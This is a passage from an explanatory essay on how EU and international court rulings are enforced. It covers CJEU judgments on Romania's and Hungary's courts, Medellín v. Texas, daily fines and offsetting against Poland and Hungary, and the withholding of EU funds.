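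The Court of Justice replied in two judgments. *Euro Box Promotion*, of 21 December 2021, arose from prosecutions for serious corruption. Romania's Constitutional Court had found fault with the composition of the High Court's panels and with how investigators had gathered some evidence, and its rulings threatened to undo convictions. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Arrêt dans les affaires jointes C-357/19 Euro Box Promotion e.a* (2021), EU law forbids judges to apply such rulings where, together with limitation periods, they create a systemic risk of impunity. Judges must be able to disapply a constitutional court's decision without risking discipline. Two days later, the Constitutional Court announced that the judgment could take effect only after Romania amended its constitution.

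*Euro Box* also extended the EU's requirement of judicial independence to constitutional courts. *From Romania with Love* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) interprets this as a message to Poland. The Court of Justice eventually applied the requirement to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in case C-448/23.

The second judgment, *RS*, of 22 February 2022, dealt with decision 390/2021 directly. A man's complaint about the length of an investigation into several judges and prosecutors brought the special section before the Court of Appeal in Craiova. That court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether it could review the section's legal basis, and whether its judges could face discipline for doing so. The Court of Justice held that ordinary judges must be free to carry out the review. It also held, as the law firm Ganado summarises, that a constitutional court may not refuse to follow a preliminary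 ruling because it considers that the Court of Justice has exceeded its jurisdiction. A state may not discipline a judge for disregarding a constitutional court's refusal of this kind.

Romania's parliament abolished the special section in March 2022, and later that year it repealed the specific offence of disobeying the Constitutional Court. Romanian judges kept sending questions to the Court of Justice. In *Lin* (2023), the Court of Appeal in Brașov asked about Constitutional Court decisions that had caused many fraud prosecutions to run out of time. The Court of Justice answered that judges could respect those decisions, but not a further domestic rule that applied their benefits to earlier stages of a case.

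The Brașov court went back to the Court of Justice with *Energotehnica*, a case about an electrician's death at work. A Constitutional Court decision required the criminal court to accept an administrative court's finding that there had been no workplace accident, even though the victim's family might have had no part in those proceedings. In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that a judge need not follow such a decision (Baldari 2024, in *EU Court*). According to Scarcello (2024), it also had to address again whether Romanian judges could be disciplined for disapplying Constitutional Court decisions.

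The references from Brașov show that decision 390/2021 did not stop judges from referring questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. They are weaker evidence that judges felt safe, because the question about discipline was referred again after *RS* should have settled it. Referring a question is also less risky than disapplying a constitutional court's decision, and a judge who follows the constitutional court without referring a question never appears in Luxembourg's case list. It is therefore uncertain how widely Romanian judges have used the power to disapply such decisions, which *Euro Box* and *RS* confirmed.

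### Hungary's secret security files

In Hungary the main obstacle was the Kúria, the supreme court. A district judge asked the EU Court of Justice whether a Swedish defendant had received adequate interpretation at his trial. The Kúria declared the request unlawful, and the judge faced disciplinary proceedings. In November 2021 the Court of Justice held that the lower court had to disregard the Kúria's decision (Euronews, 2021).

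The longer dispute concerned foreigners whom Hungary, citing national security, refused to let stay. A security agency would give the immigration authority an opinion without reasons, and the authority had to follow it. Neither the authority nor the foreigner could see the file. Judges could see it, and Hungarian courts considered that enough. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) recounts the litigation from the perspective of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the human rights organisation that ran it and employs her.

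In *ZZ* (2013), a case about the free movement of EU citizens, the Court of Justice held that a person must always learn "the essence of the grounds" against him. Hungary's authorities argued that this applied only to free movement. In *GM* (2022), the Court of Justice imposed the same standard in a Hungarian asylum case and held that a judge's access to the file could not replace the applicant's. Hungarian courts then ordered new procedures in similar asylum cases. In several, Matevžič writes, the agencies decided that the person was no longer a security risk rather than disclose their reasons. In others, they disclosed a single sentence citing an article of the criminal code.

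The authorities made no concessions outside asylum law. One judge referred the question for immigration cases, but the immigration office withdrew the contested decision, which ended the reference. The office later made a similar decision, but by then a different judge had the case. The Kúria's practice did not change either. In a case that later went to the European Court of Human Rights, a Budapest court accepted in September 2022 that a security agency's recommendation bound the immigration authority. The Kúria declined to review that judgment in March 2023, after *GM*.

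A court in Szeged finally succeeded in referring the question to the Court of Justice. In *NW and PQ* (April 2024), the Court extended the right to foreigners whose residence depends on a family member with EU citizenship.

The *NW and PQ* ruling then had to pass through the Kúria's uniformity panel. The panel consists of the court's president, vice-president and 40 senior judges, and its interpretations bind other courts. Anna Madarasi and Tamás Kende explain in Verfassungsblog's *To Uniformity and Beyond* (2025) that a chamber of the Kúria must ask the panel before departing from a precedent, even when a judgment of the EU Court of Justice requires it to depart. They consider this incompatible with *Simmenthal*. Lower courts have somewhat more freedom, though accounts differ on how much. Madarasi and Kende write that lower courts may depart from the Kúria's precedents if they give reasons,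 but risk an extraordinary appeal to the panel. Matevžič writes that no court may depart from the panel's own uniformity decisions.

The panel issued uniformity decision 3/2025 in January 2025. In its summary, *Hungary / Supreme Court / 3/2025. JEH* (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) presents the decision as compliance. It says the Kúria abandoned its old case law and told courts that the state may not use information against a person after wrongly withholding it from him. Matevžič says that the panel summarised *NW and PQ* correctly and then departed from it. Under the new procedure, a public prosecutor reads the secret file and tells the judge whether the person is dangerous, but the person still learns nothing.

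PQ, whose case had led to *NW and PQ*, brought the matter back to Luxembourg. He came to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and lives there with his Hungarian partner and their two Hungarian children. He applied for a settlement permit in 2020, but the authorities refused it, ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years. On 16 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled for him again in *Bukla*. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-26/25* (2026), a prosecutor who sees the file but may not disclose it does not sufficiently protect the person's rights. This supports Matevžič's account of how the new procedure worked.

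Under *Bukla*, if the agencies keep their reasons for an expulsion secret, the national court must be able to draw conclusions from that refusal and judge the expulsion only on what the state has disclosed. The ruling does not oblige Hungary to open its files or to give the court the power to declassify them. According to mfor.hu's *Újabb pofont kapott Magyarország az uniós bíróságtól*, the Helsinki Committee also stressed that the Kúria may not influence how lower courts apply EU law.

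Hungarian critics see this line of cases as a transfer of power that nobody voted for. In another immigration case in November 2025, the Court of Justice told Hungarian judges to follow its interpretation over the Kúria's. The Center for Fundamental Rights called the step unprecedented, but the Court had said the same about the Kúria in the interpreter case in 2021 and in *Global Ink Trade* in 2024. Magyar Nemzet's *EU Court of Justice Issues Yet Another Pro-Migration Decision Violating Sovereignty* (2025), which carried the Center's analysis, repeated the familiar objection that the treaties do not mention primacy.

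Enforcement through Hungarian courts took few resources but was slow. Thirteen years passed between *ZZ* and *Bukla*, and PQ had waited six years since his application. Hungary's authorities and the Kúria read each ruling as narrowly as they could, so litigants had to win the same point again for the next category of foreigner. The rulings still helped people, including the asylum seekers whom the agencies stopped calling dangerous. The effect of *Bukla* itself will be hard to tell because Hungarian voters had replaced Viktor Orbán's government three months before the judgment. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) records that parliament also amended the constitution three days before the judgment to change how judicial leaders take and lose office.

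### Avena in the Texas courts

ICJ judgments cannot be enforced in American courts in a comparable way. José Medellín, one of the 51 Mexican nationals in *Avena*, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Texas in 1993. The police did not tell him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to, and a Texas court sentenced him to death. The consulate learned of the case only in 1997. By then, Texas's procedural default rule barred him from relying on the violation because he had not raised it at trial.

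The ICJ held that American courts had to review the convictions regardless of such rules. Weisburd (2005), in *International Judicial Decisions, Domestic Courts, and the Foreign Affairs Power*, argues that the ICJ misread the treaty, which lists rights to consular help but does not prescribe a remedy in criminal trials. He cites a State Department survey that found no country, among the treaty's roughly 165 parties, that overturns convictions because these rights were violated. President George W. Bush's administration also told the Supreme Court that the ICJ was wrong. Bush nevertheless ordered state courts to comply in February 2005. A week later, the United States withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had sued, to prevent another such judgment.

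Texas's highest criminal court refused to follow the president's order. The case returned to the Supreme Court, where the outcome depended on whether the treaties behind *Avena* were self-executing. The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but since *Foster v. Neilson* (1829) American judges have applied a treaty without an implementing statute only if it is self-executing.

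In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a majority of six on the US Supreme Court held that International Court of Justice (ICJ) judgments were not automatically enforceable in American courts, and that the president's order could not make them so. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments. Chief Justice John Roberts read this as a promise that the political branches would act in future, rather than an instruction to judges. He also noted that the Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. If American courts enforced every ICJ judgment automatically, the veto would serve no purpose.

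Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, replied that it makes little sense to search a treaty's text for a statement about its domestic effect. States give treaties domestic effect in different ways, and Britain always requires a statute, so the drafters of a multilateral treaty have no reason to address the question. His objection to the majority's method is strong, but the veto still suggests that the governments that wrote the Charter expected enforcement to be political.

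On 16 July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while it considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed him on 5 August. In January 2009 the ICJ held that the United States had breached the order, and Congress never passed the implementing statute.

In Oklahoma, by contrast, the highest criminal court stayed the execution of Osbaldo Torres, another of the Mexicans named in *Avena*, in May 2004, and the governor commuted his sentence to life imprisonment. American law therefore allowed a US state to comply with the ruling but did not require it to.

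Young (2008) points out in *Supranational Rulings as Judgments and Precedents* that American judges routinely enforce foreign arbitrators' awards. They are therefore not hostile to foreign decisions as such. In one case, an American company abandoned construction of a paperboard mill in Egypt after the 1967 war and lost the arbitration. It argued that enforcing the award would violate American public policy because Washington had withdrawn its own support for the project, but the court enforced it anyway. Judges enforce these awards because Congress wrote the treaty on arbitral awards into a federal statute.

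Young also thinks judges are right to find it easier to enforce a judgment, which settles one dispute, than to accept a foreign court's reading of the law for everyone. That distinction would have helped Medellín, because the ICJ had decided his own case, but he still had no statute making the decision enforceable in American courts. The comparison suggests that if a state wants its courts to carry out an international body's rulings, it should legislate when it joins the body, before there is a ruling anyone wants to resist.

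### Where domestic enforcement fails

Enforcement through a state's own courts depends on judges being able to use their power without being punished. In November 2019 Paweł Juszczyszyn, a Polish judge hearing an appeal, relied on a Court of Justice judgment from the day before to question whether the judge below had been properly appointed. The Disciplinary Chamber suspended him and cut his pay by 40 per cent, and the suspension lasted more than two years. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (2022) that Poland had violated his rights, but by then other Polish judges had seen that they could be punished for asking such a question. The ban in *RS* on disciplining judges has the same weakness, because someone outside the country has to enforce it if the disciplinary body ignores it.

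Many international obligations also give individuals no right to sue. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. American citizens living in Nicaragua asked a US court to stop their government from funding the Contras. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 1988. It ruled that the UN Charter gives private persons no right to enforce an ICJ judgment and that a later act of Congress prevails over a treaty in American courts. In the EU, individuals can often sue, but only if EU law covers their situation. PQ could rely on his children's EU citizenship. A foreigner facing the same secret file without such a connection might have no claim under EU law.

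Courts rarely rule on foreign policy or defence, even in the EU. Orbán's government challenged a decision to send Ukraine the interest on frozen Russian assets through a fund for military aid, arguing that the other members had ignored Hungary's veto. Gândul's *Curtea UE respinge contestația lui Orban pe banii rusești* reports that the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, held that it had no jurisdiction over a strategic choice in foreign and security policy. A domestic court is even less likely to rule on a breach of an arms agreement. The injured party is usually another government, which rarely sues in the offender's courts, and a citizen who suspects a breach would need evidence that her own government keeps secret.

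## Daily fines and deduction from payments

When a government stops its own judges from applying a ruling, the pressure to comply has to come from outside. In the EU, the Court of Justice can fine a member state for every day it fails to comply, and the European Commission can collect the money without the government's cooperation. Since 2021 the Court has used this power against Poland and Hungary on a larger scale than ever before. The Commission has found it far easier to collect the money than to get the two governments to change their laws.

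### Two routes to a fine

The Court of Justice ordinarily fines states under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which normally takes two judgments. In the first, the Court finds that a state has broken EU law, and the state must put this right. If it does not, the Commission may bring a second case, in which it must propose a financial sanction, according to the European Commission's *Financial sanctions*. The Court can order a lump sum for the time the breach has already lasted, a periodic penalty payment for each further day, or both. Under Article 260(3), the Court can fine a state in the first judgment if the state has failed to notify the national measures implementing a directive, which is an EU law that each member must turn into its own legislation. That fine cannot exceed the amount the Commission asked for.

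Greece was the first state to pay a daily fine. In 1992 the Court found that it had failed to deal with waste that local authorities were tipping into a ravine on Crete. Greece still had not complied in July 2000, when the Court ordered it to pay €20,000 a day. It closed the dump the following year, after nine months of payments totalling about €5.4 million.

Article 279, which lets the Court order interim measures, offers a faster route, although its text does not mention money. In 2017, Poland kept logging in the ancient forest of Białowieża despite an interim order to stop, and argued that only Article 260 permits fines. The Court answered that the power to order interim measures includes the power to make them effective, and warned Poland that it would have to pay at least €100,000 a day if it continued. Poland largely stopped logging, and the Court never imposed the fine.

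Poland's objection was reasonable. Under Article 260 a state normally pays only after losing twice, but under Article 279 it may have to pay before it has lost at all. A single judge, the Court's vice-president, made the orders in both Polish cases described below. But a final judgment cannot undo the felling of a forest or give a judge back two years of her career, and an interim measure protects neither if a state can ignore it without being fined. The main practical difference between the two articles is speed. The vice-president fined Poland three and a half months after ordering it to suspend its disciplinary rules for judges, while Hungary's fine under Article 260 came three and a half years after the first judgment against it.

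### The formula, and why the Court departs from it

The Commission calculates the daily penalty it proposes under Article 260 by multiplying four numbers:

- **A flat rate**, which has been €3,560 a day since March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026).
- **Seriousness**, from 1 to 20, which reflects how important the rules are and whom the breach harms.
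- **Duration**, from 1 to 3, which rises by 0.1 for each month since the first judgment.
- **Capacity to pay**, called the n factor, which compares the state's gross domestic product (GDP) with the average for the member states. It is 6.49 for Germany, 1.27 for Poland, 0.31 for Hungary and 0.03 for Malta.

Until 2025, population also counted for a third of the n factor. The Court rejected this in April 2024, in a case against Poland, because a large population does not necessarily make a state better able to pay. The European Commission's *Modification of the calculation method for financial sanctions* (2025) therefore left GDP as the only measure.

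If the Commission rated a Hungarian breach at 10 for seriousness and returned to the Court twenty months after the first judgment, making the duration factor 2, it would propose a fine of €3,560 × 10 × 2 × 0.31, or €22,072 a day. For the same breach by Germany, it would propose €462,088 a day. The Commission calculates the lump sum similarly, with a flat rate of €1,190 for each day of the past breach and a minimum for each country (€1,030,000 for Hungary).

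The Court can ignore all of this, and it did so in the Hungarian asylum case. The Commission had asked for a little over €16,000 a day, according to Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024), and the Court ordered €1 million a day, about sixty times as much. Even with seriousness and duration at their maximum, the formula gives only €66,216 a day for Hungary at 2026 values.

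The European Commission says that a penalty must exceed the benefit the state gains from the breach, but its formula contains no figure for that benefit. This hardly matters when a government is late in building a sewage plant, because it saves little by delaying and would rather have the plant than the dispute. But a government that wants to control its judges or close its border gains something that GDP does not measure. The Court's increase from €16,000 to €1 million is best understood as an attempt to account for that kind of gain, though it is unclear how the Court arrived at the figure.

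### Poland's disciplinary rules for judges

In December 2019 Poland passed a law that limited judges' power to question one another's appointments and widened the grounds for punishing them. The Commission sued on 1 April 2021. On 14 July the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend several of the rules, including those that let the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber decide cases about judges. That same day Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in P 7/20 that an earlier interim measure about the chamber was unconstitutional.

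The chamber went on working. On 27 October the vice-president ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day, starting on 3 November, when Poland received notice of the order. A law of 9 June 2022, in force from 15 July, closed the chamber. The vice-president later found that this carried out much of the interim measure but not all of it, and halved the penalty from 21 April 2023. It stopped when the Court gave its final judgment against Poland on 5 June. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025), a press release, gives the dates, from which the total follows:

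- 3 November 2021 to 20 April 2023: 534 days at €1 million, or €534 million.
- 21 April to 4 June 2023: 45 days at €500,000, or €22.5 million.

Poland therefore owed €556.5 million before interest. It refused to pay, and the Commission collected by offsetting.

Offsetting works because the EU regularly sends its members money, such as farm subsidies and grants for poorer regions. When a state misses the deadline for paying a penalty, the Commission deducts the debt, with interest, from these payments, and does so again as new daily amounts fall due. The EU's financial rules authorise the deductions, so the Commission needs no further court judgment. It also has little alternative, because the usual method of enforcing an EU money order, through national courts and bailiffs, is not available against states.

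Poland asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul six of the deductions. They covered the period from the closure of the chamber to the end of the case and came to about €320.2 million with interest. Poland mainly argued that the 2022 law had ended its obligation. Failing that, it argued that it had owed only half the daily amount since the law took effect, because the vice-president had later halved the penalty on the basis of that law. This second claim was worth about €140 million, for 280 days at €500,000.

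The General Court dismissed both arguments on 5 February 2025. It held that the vice-president's reduction applied only from the day he made it, and that the Commission had no discretion to collect less in the meantime. If the Commission could adjust a penalty whenever a state had partly complied, the judge's order would lose its authority.

The General Court also held that the case law of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal could not call the debt into question. The press release cites P 7/20 as declaring the penalty unconstitutional, but the tribunal decided that case more than three months before the penalty existed. The error does not affect the result, because the General Court treated the tribunal's view as irrelevant to the debt.

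This holding shows the advantage of offsetting over enforcement through a state's own courts. Poland's constitutional court can forbid Polish officials to pay a fine and Polish judges to apply a ruling, but it cannot stop the European Commission from deducting the fine from EU payments to Poland. The constitutional objection may still persuade people in Poland, but it does not prevent the deduction.

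Donald Tusk's government had been in office for over a year by then, and it blamed its predecessor for the penalties. It still announced an appeal, though Europe minister Adam Szłapka conceded that the situation would be "very difficult", Notes from Poland (2025) reported. No ruling on such an appeal had emerged by early December 2026. Its prospects had worsened in January 2026, when the Court of Justice ruled on the same kind of claim in a dispute about a coal mine.

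### The Turów mine

Turów is an open-pit mine for lignite, a low-grade coal, close to Poland's borders with the Czech Republic and Germany. The Czech Republic sued in February 2021, complaining that Poland had unlawfully extended the mine's life. On 21 May the vice-president ordered Poland to stop mining at once. Poland kept mining, and on 20 September, at the Czech Republic's request, the vice-president imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. The money went to the EU budget, not to the Czech Republic.

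The two governments settled on 3 February 2022, and the Court removed the case from its register the next day. The penalty had run for 137 days and totalled €68.5 million. Days later the Commission began to deduct it, the first time the EU had done this, according to Notes from Poland. *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) lists five decisions to deduct the penalty between February and May.

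Poland replied that the settlement had cancelled the debt retroactively. The General Court rejected this argument in 2024, and the Court of Justice dismissed Poland's appeal on 22 January 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026), the penalty serves the general interest in having EU law applied, so the parties cannot cancel it by agreement. The judge who imposed a penalty can lift it for the future but cannot cancel amounts already due. Under Poland's interpretation, a state could ignore an interim order for as long as the case lasted, settle just before the judgment and owe nothing.

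The Court added that such a penalty is preventive, not punitive. It is hard to see what the penalty prevented in this dispute, since Poland had never obeyed the order to stop mining, and by 2026 there was nothing left to prevent. The Court's description makes more sense if the penalty is meant to deter the next government, which now knows that it will still owe the debt after the dispute ends.

### Hungary's asylum rules

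After the migration crisis of 2015 and 2016, Hungary built a fence on its border with Serbia, held asylum seekers in closed transit zones there and sent migrants back across the border. On 17 December 2020 the Court of Justice found that Hungary had restricted access to the asylum procedure, detained applicants unlawfully and removed people without the required safeguards. By then Hungary had closed the transit zones and replaced them with a rule that asylum seekers must first register their intention to apply at a Hungarian embassy abroad, which made applying even harder.

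Viktor Orbán's government took the EU Court of Justice's 2020 judgment to Hungary's Constitutional Court. Justice minister Judit Varga asked whether Hungary could carry out an EU obligation if foreigners with no right to stay might then remain indefinitely and become part of the population. In December 2021, in Decision 32/2021, the Constitutional Court declined to review the judgment or the primacy of EU law, because it could not do so on a request to interpret the Hungarian constitution.

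But the court added that where the EU exercises a shared power ineffectively, Hungary may exercise that power itself until the EU acts. It also counted Hungary's right to determine its own population as part of the country's constitutional identity. It left others to judge whether the EU had in fact been ineffective on migration. Unlike Poland's government, the Hungarian government therefore got no order from its court to disobey Luxembourg, but it could use the ruling's language to defend rules it had no intention of changing.

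The Commission went back to the Court in February 2022. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million and a further €1 million a day, of which €900,000 is for breaching the rules on asylum procedures and €100,000 for those on deportation. Barrett's *Introductory Note to Case C-123/22, Comm'n v. Hung. (C.J.E.U.)* calls the lump sum a record and the daily penalty "record-equalling". Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian government owes Brussels EUR 240 million in fines* reported that the Commission gave Hungary 45 days to pay. Stol.it's *EU-Asylpakt* notes that Hungary did not pay and that the Commission turned to deducting the fines from payments to Hungary.

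The daily penalty runs from the day of the judgment until Hungary complies. By 3 December 2026 it had run for 904 days, which brought the total, including the lump sum, to €1.104 billion before interest. The same calculation gives €930 million for mid-June 2026, the figure the Hungarian daily Népszava published at the time.

Péter Magyar, who became prime minister after the April election, had promised to settle the matter quickly but also to keep the border closed to irregular migrants. Another €69 million in fines accrued in roughly his first ten weeks. In Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate*, he calls the penalty unfair, arguing that nearly every member state now wants tougher borders. He asks for the money back and remarks that the EU budget needs a unanimous vote.

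The Commission did not publicly take up the suggestion. Its spokesman said in September that the fine came from a judgment of the Court, so the way to end it was to address the Court's concerns, according to Világgazdaság's *Itt a válasz Brüsszelből* (2026). Magyar conceded that nobody could simply suspend the judgment. After Turów, a refund through the courts looks unlikely, which leaves a political bargain over other funds.

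Magyar's government has a better legal argument based on the EU's new migration and asylum pact, which took effect in June 2026. According to Magyar Nemzet's *Mutatjuk, meddig marad még hatályban a migrációs válsághelyzet miatti jogrend* (2026), the government says Hungary is still paying for breaking rules that the EU has since replaced. The pact is stricter towards asylum seekers and lets states hold some of them at the border for up to three months during a fast procedure. But it still requires a procedure, and Népszava points out that Hungary has built neither the facilities nor the legal framework for one. The embassy rule would also be difficult to defend under the new law.

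By early December a deal seemed close. Márton Hajdu, who chairs the Hungarian parliament's foreign affairs committee and advises Magyar, told Euronews' *Hungary nears deal with Brussels to end €1 million daily migration fine* (2026) that the penalty could end soon. The plan depends on the embassy rule and the state of crisis that Hungary declared over mass migration, both of which expire at the end of the year. Portfolio's *Egyetlen húzással inthet búcsút a magyar kormány a milliárdos uniós büntetésnek* (2026) describes an idea that Magyar had suggested in September. Hungary would apply a new regime for one day, which would formally meet the conditions and end the fine. The next day it would introduce rules just as strict as the old ones but structured differently to be compatible with EU law.

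In a 2014 case about a penalty against Portugal, the Court held that the Commission, when collecting a penalty, may not decide for itself that a new national law still falls short if the Court has never examined that law. The Commission has to bring fresh proceedings. If Hungary repealed its old rules and passed different ones, it might therefore stop the daily fine and gain several years. It is unclear whether the Court would accept one day of compliance followed by the old policy in new wording. The experts consulted for Euronews' *Expiring emergency migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) doubted that letting the two measures lapse would satisfy it. The Commission told a Hungarian member of the European Parliament in late November that Hungary must carry out the judgments in full. Hungary's draft budget for 2027 already leaves the fine out.

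### What the money bought

Most states comply long before anyone fines them. The Commission has said for years that it settles over nine in ten infringement cases without going to court. No official figure seems to exist for how many of the remaining states comply between the first judgment and the second. The Court has imposed fines in a second judgment only a few dozen times since 2000, against many hundreds of first judgments, so compliance at that stage must be common. But the low number of fines overstates compliance, because the Commission chooses which states to take back to court and sometimes waits for years.

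These cases are also a poor guide to the disputes with Poland and Hungary, whose governments wanted what the Court had condemned. The typical infringement is passing a law late or neglecting a landfill. No minister has much to gain from that, and a fine gives the finance ministry a reason to press the responsible department.

The disciplinary case is the best evidence that fines can make such a government comply. Poland closed the chamber about eight months after the penalty began. But the EU was also withholding a much larger sum in pandemic recovery money until Poland made that change, and nobody can separate the effects of the two. The remaining rules stayed in force even though Poland was still losing €1 million a day.

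The fine did not stop mining at Turów for even a day. It may have hastened the settlement, since each week of talks cost Poland another €3.5 million that it would never recover.

The Hungarian penalty produced no change in the asylum rules in nearly two years under Orbán. This was not because it was lighter than the Polish one, since €1 million weighs about four times as heavily on Hungary's economy as on Poland's, judging by the n factors.

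A government may have good reasons to keep losing the money. The Hungarian penalty costs €365 million a year, which is less than €40 per inhabitant, and Orbán had built several election campaigns on keeping migrants out. Offsetting also makes the loss easy to overlook, because parliament does not have to vote for a transfer to Brussels. Brussels deducts the penalty from its payments to the country, and the treasury fills the gap. A prime minister can present the deduction as an injustice to the country, whereas signing a cheque would look like an admission of fault. If he loses office while the penalty is still running, his successor inherits the rest of the bill, as Magyar did.

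Magyar's first months suggest that the size of the sum matters a good deal. Mediafax's *Ungaria, aproape de deblocarea a 10 miliarde de euro din fondurile UE* (2026) reported that over the summer of 2026 his parliament changed more than 100 laws, mostly on corruption and the courts, to release almost €10 billion in frozen recovery funds. It did not change the asylum rules. The comparison is imperfect, because Magyar had campaigned on recovering the money, while reopening the border to asylum seekers would have given the party he had just beaten an issue to use against him. Still, a government that can cover a fine from its annual budget can treat it as the price of a policy. Defenders of the Hungarian penalty can reply, probably correctly, that without it Budapest would have had little reason to negotiate over asylum.

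Offsetting also requires the creditor to owe the debtor something. Poland and Hungary both receive far more from the EU than they pay in. A rich member such as Germany pays in more than it gets, but the Commission could still deduct a fine from its farm and regional money. The International Court of Justice has no budget to distribute among states and no power to fine them, and most treaty bodies are in the same position. Even within the EU, the Commission can deduct only from payments that are due, so it cannot collect fines from money it has frozen over the rule of law while the freeze lasts.

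## Withholding funds until the law changes

Daily penalties cost Poland €625 million in the disputes over its judges and the Turów mine. Over much of the same period, the EU withheld up to €137 billion from Poland, more than two hundred times as much, because of its government's changes to the courts.

When the EU withholds funds, a government gets none of that money until it changes the law and satisfies the Commission that it has done so, whereas under a daily penalty it can keep its policy and let the Commission deduct the money. The EU can withhold funds without first getting a court judgment against the state, and it has no debt to collect. But the Commission and the other governments decide whether to release the money, and they usually want something else from the same state, such as its vote on Ukraine.

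### Three sets of conditions

Regulation 2020/2092, known as the Conditionality Regulation, has applied since January 2021. It lets the EU withhold money over a breach of the rule of law only if the Commission shows that the breach affects the management of the EU budget or the EU's financial interests, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". If prosecutors never pursue fraud in public contracts, for example, the EU money in those contracts is at risk. The Commission notifies the government, hears its answer and proposes measures in proportion to the risk. The Council, where national governments sit, then decides by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so one government cannot block the measures alone to protect an ally. A state that loses funds must still pay the farmers, students and firms to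 whom it had promised the money.

The EU set up the Recovery and Resilience Facility in 2021 to help its members recover from the pandemic. Each state agrees a plan with milestones, such as passing a law, and targets, such as buying a set number of electric buses, and the Commission pays in instalments as the state reaches them. The Council approves the plans by qualified majority, but Euronews described a gentlemen's agreement under which governments do not block each other's plans once the Commission has approved them. Poland and Hungary had to meet certain milestones on courts and corruption before they could receive any regular instalment. Hungary had 27 of these "super milestones" and more than 100 ordinary ones, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions to unlock full 10bn EU* (2026).

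Cohesion funds, which support the EU's poorer regions, have conditions of their own. A state must spend them in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers independent courts, asylum and academic freedom. The state can start projects before it meets this condition, but the Commission, which alone decides when the condition is met, will not reimburse most of the cost. The EU can block the same programme under both the Charter condition and the Conditionality Regulation, so a government may satisfy one and still receive nothing.

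### Why the Court of Justice upheld the regulation

In November 2020, Hungary and Poland tried to prevent the adoption of the Conditionality Regulation by blocking the EU's seven-year budget and recovery fund, which needed every government's consent. They gave way in December, after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not apply the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its validity. The agreement delayed the regulation's use for more than a year.

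Both governments told the Court that Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union already provides a procedure for states that breach the EU's values, and that the regulation evaded that procedure's much stricter voting rules. They also argued that the EU's power to make financial rules does not extend to judging a member's legal system, and that "the rule of law" is too vague a standard.

The full Court dismissed both cases on 16 February 2022. It reasoned that Article 7 lets the EU respond to any serious breach of its values, whereas the regulation applies only where a breach endangers the budget. The Council must lift its measures once that danger ends, even if the breach continues. The Court therefore treated the regulation as a financial rule about when the EU pays out. It said the EU cannot be sure a state spends EU money properly if the state's own prosecutors and courts do not act against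 misuse. It rejected the vagueness argument because the members share a concept of the rule of law, which the Court's case law had spelled out. It added that a state cannot accept the EU's values in order to join and then disregard them.

This reasoning justifies the regulation but also limits its use. Hungary's 2021 child protection law, which restricts what minors may see about homosexuality, does not obviously endanger the budget, so the EU used the Charter condition on cohesion funds against it instead.

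### Poland: payment on a promise

The Commission approved Poland's recovery plan in June 2022, more than a year after the government had submitted it. The plan required Poland to replace the Disciplinary Chamber with an independent court, narrow the grounds for punishing judges, and review the cases of judges the chamber had suspended. Four European associations of judges sued to annul the approval. They argued that the Court of Justice's rulings entitled the suspended judges to immediate reinstatement, and that the plan offered them less. The General Court dismissed the case in 2024 because the decision did not directly concern the associations, so it did not rule on their objection. The objection was serious because a government that can receive funds on easier terms than a judgment sets has less reason to carry out the judgment in full.

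The Law and Justice (PiS) government closed the chamber in July 2022, but the Commission wanted further changes. To get the money, the government passed another bill through parliament in early 2023, which would have moved disciplinary cases to the Supreme Administrative Court. President Andrzej Duda sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges were quarrelling over who was their lawful president and could not assemble a full bench for months. The tribunal struck the bill down on 11 December 2023.

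Donald Tusk's government took office two days later. In February 2024 its justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented the other EU governments with a plan to restore judicial independence through a series of bills. On 29 February, before any of the bills had become law, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, about €60 billion of it recovery money and the rest cohesion funds.

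The Commission held that Poland had met the conditions attached to the money, which were narrower than Bodnar's plan. It relied on the 2022 law that closed the chamber and on steps and commitments by the new ministers. This is a fair reading of the recovery milestones, which dealt mainly with judicial discipline. But PiS had passed the 2022 law, and the Commission had not considered it sufficient while PiS was in power.

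Duda then blocked much of the programme. In August 2024 he referred the bill on the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes judges, to the Constitutional Tribunal, but the payments continued. The Brussels Times' *EU gives green light for €7.2 billion payment to Poland* (2026) reported that the instalment Poland requested in December 2025 would bring its total to €34.15 billion, or 62.4 per cent of a recovery plan now worth €54.71 billion.

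### Hungary: four years of frozen money

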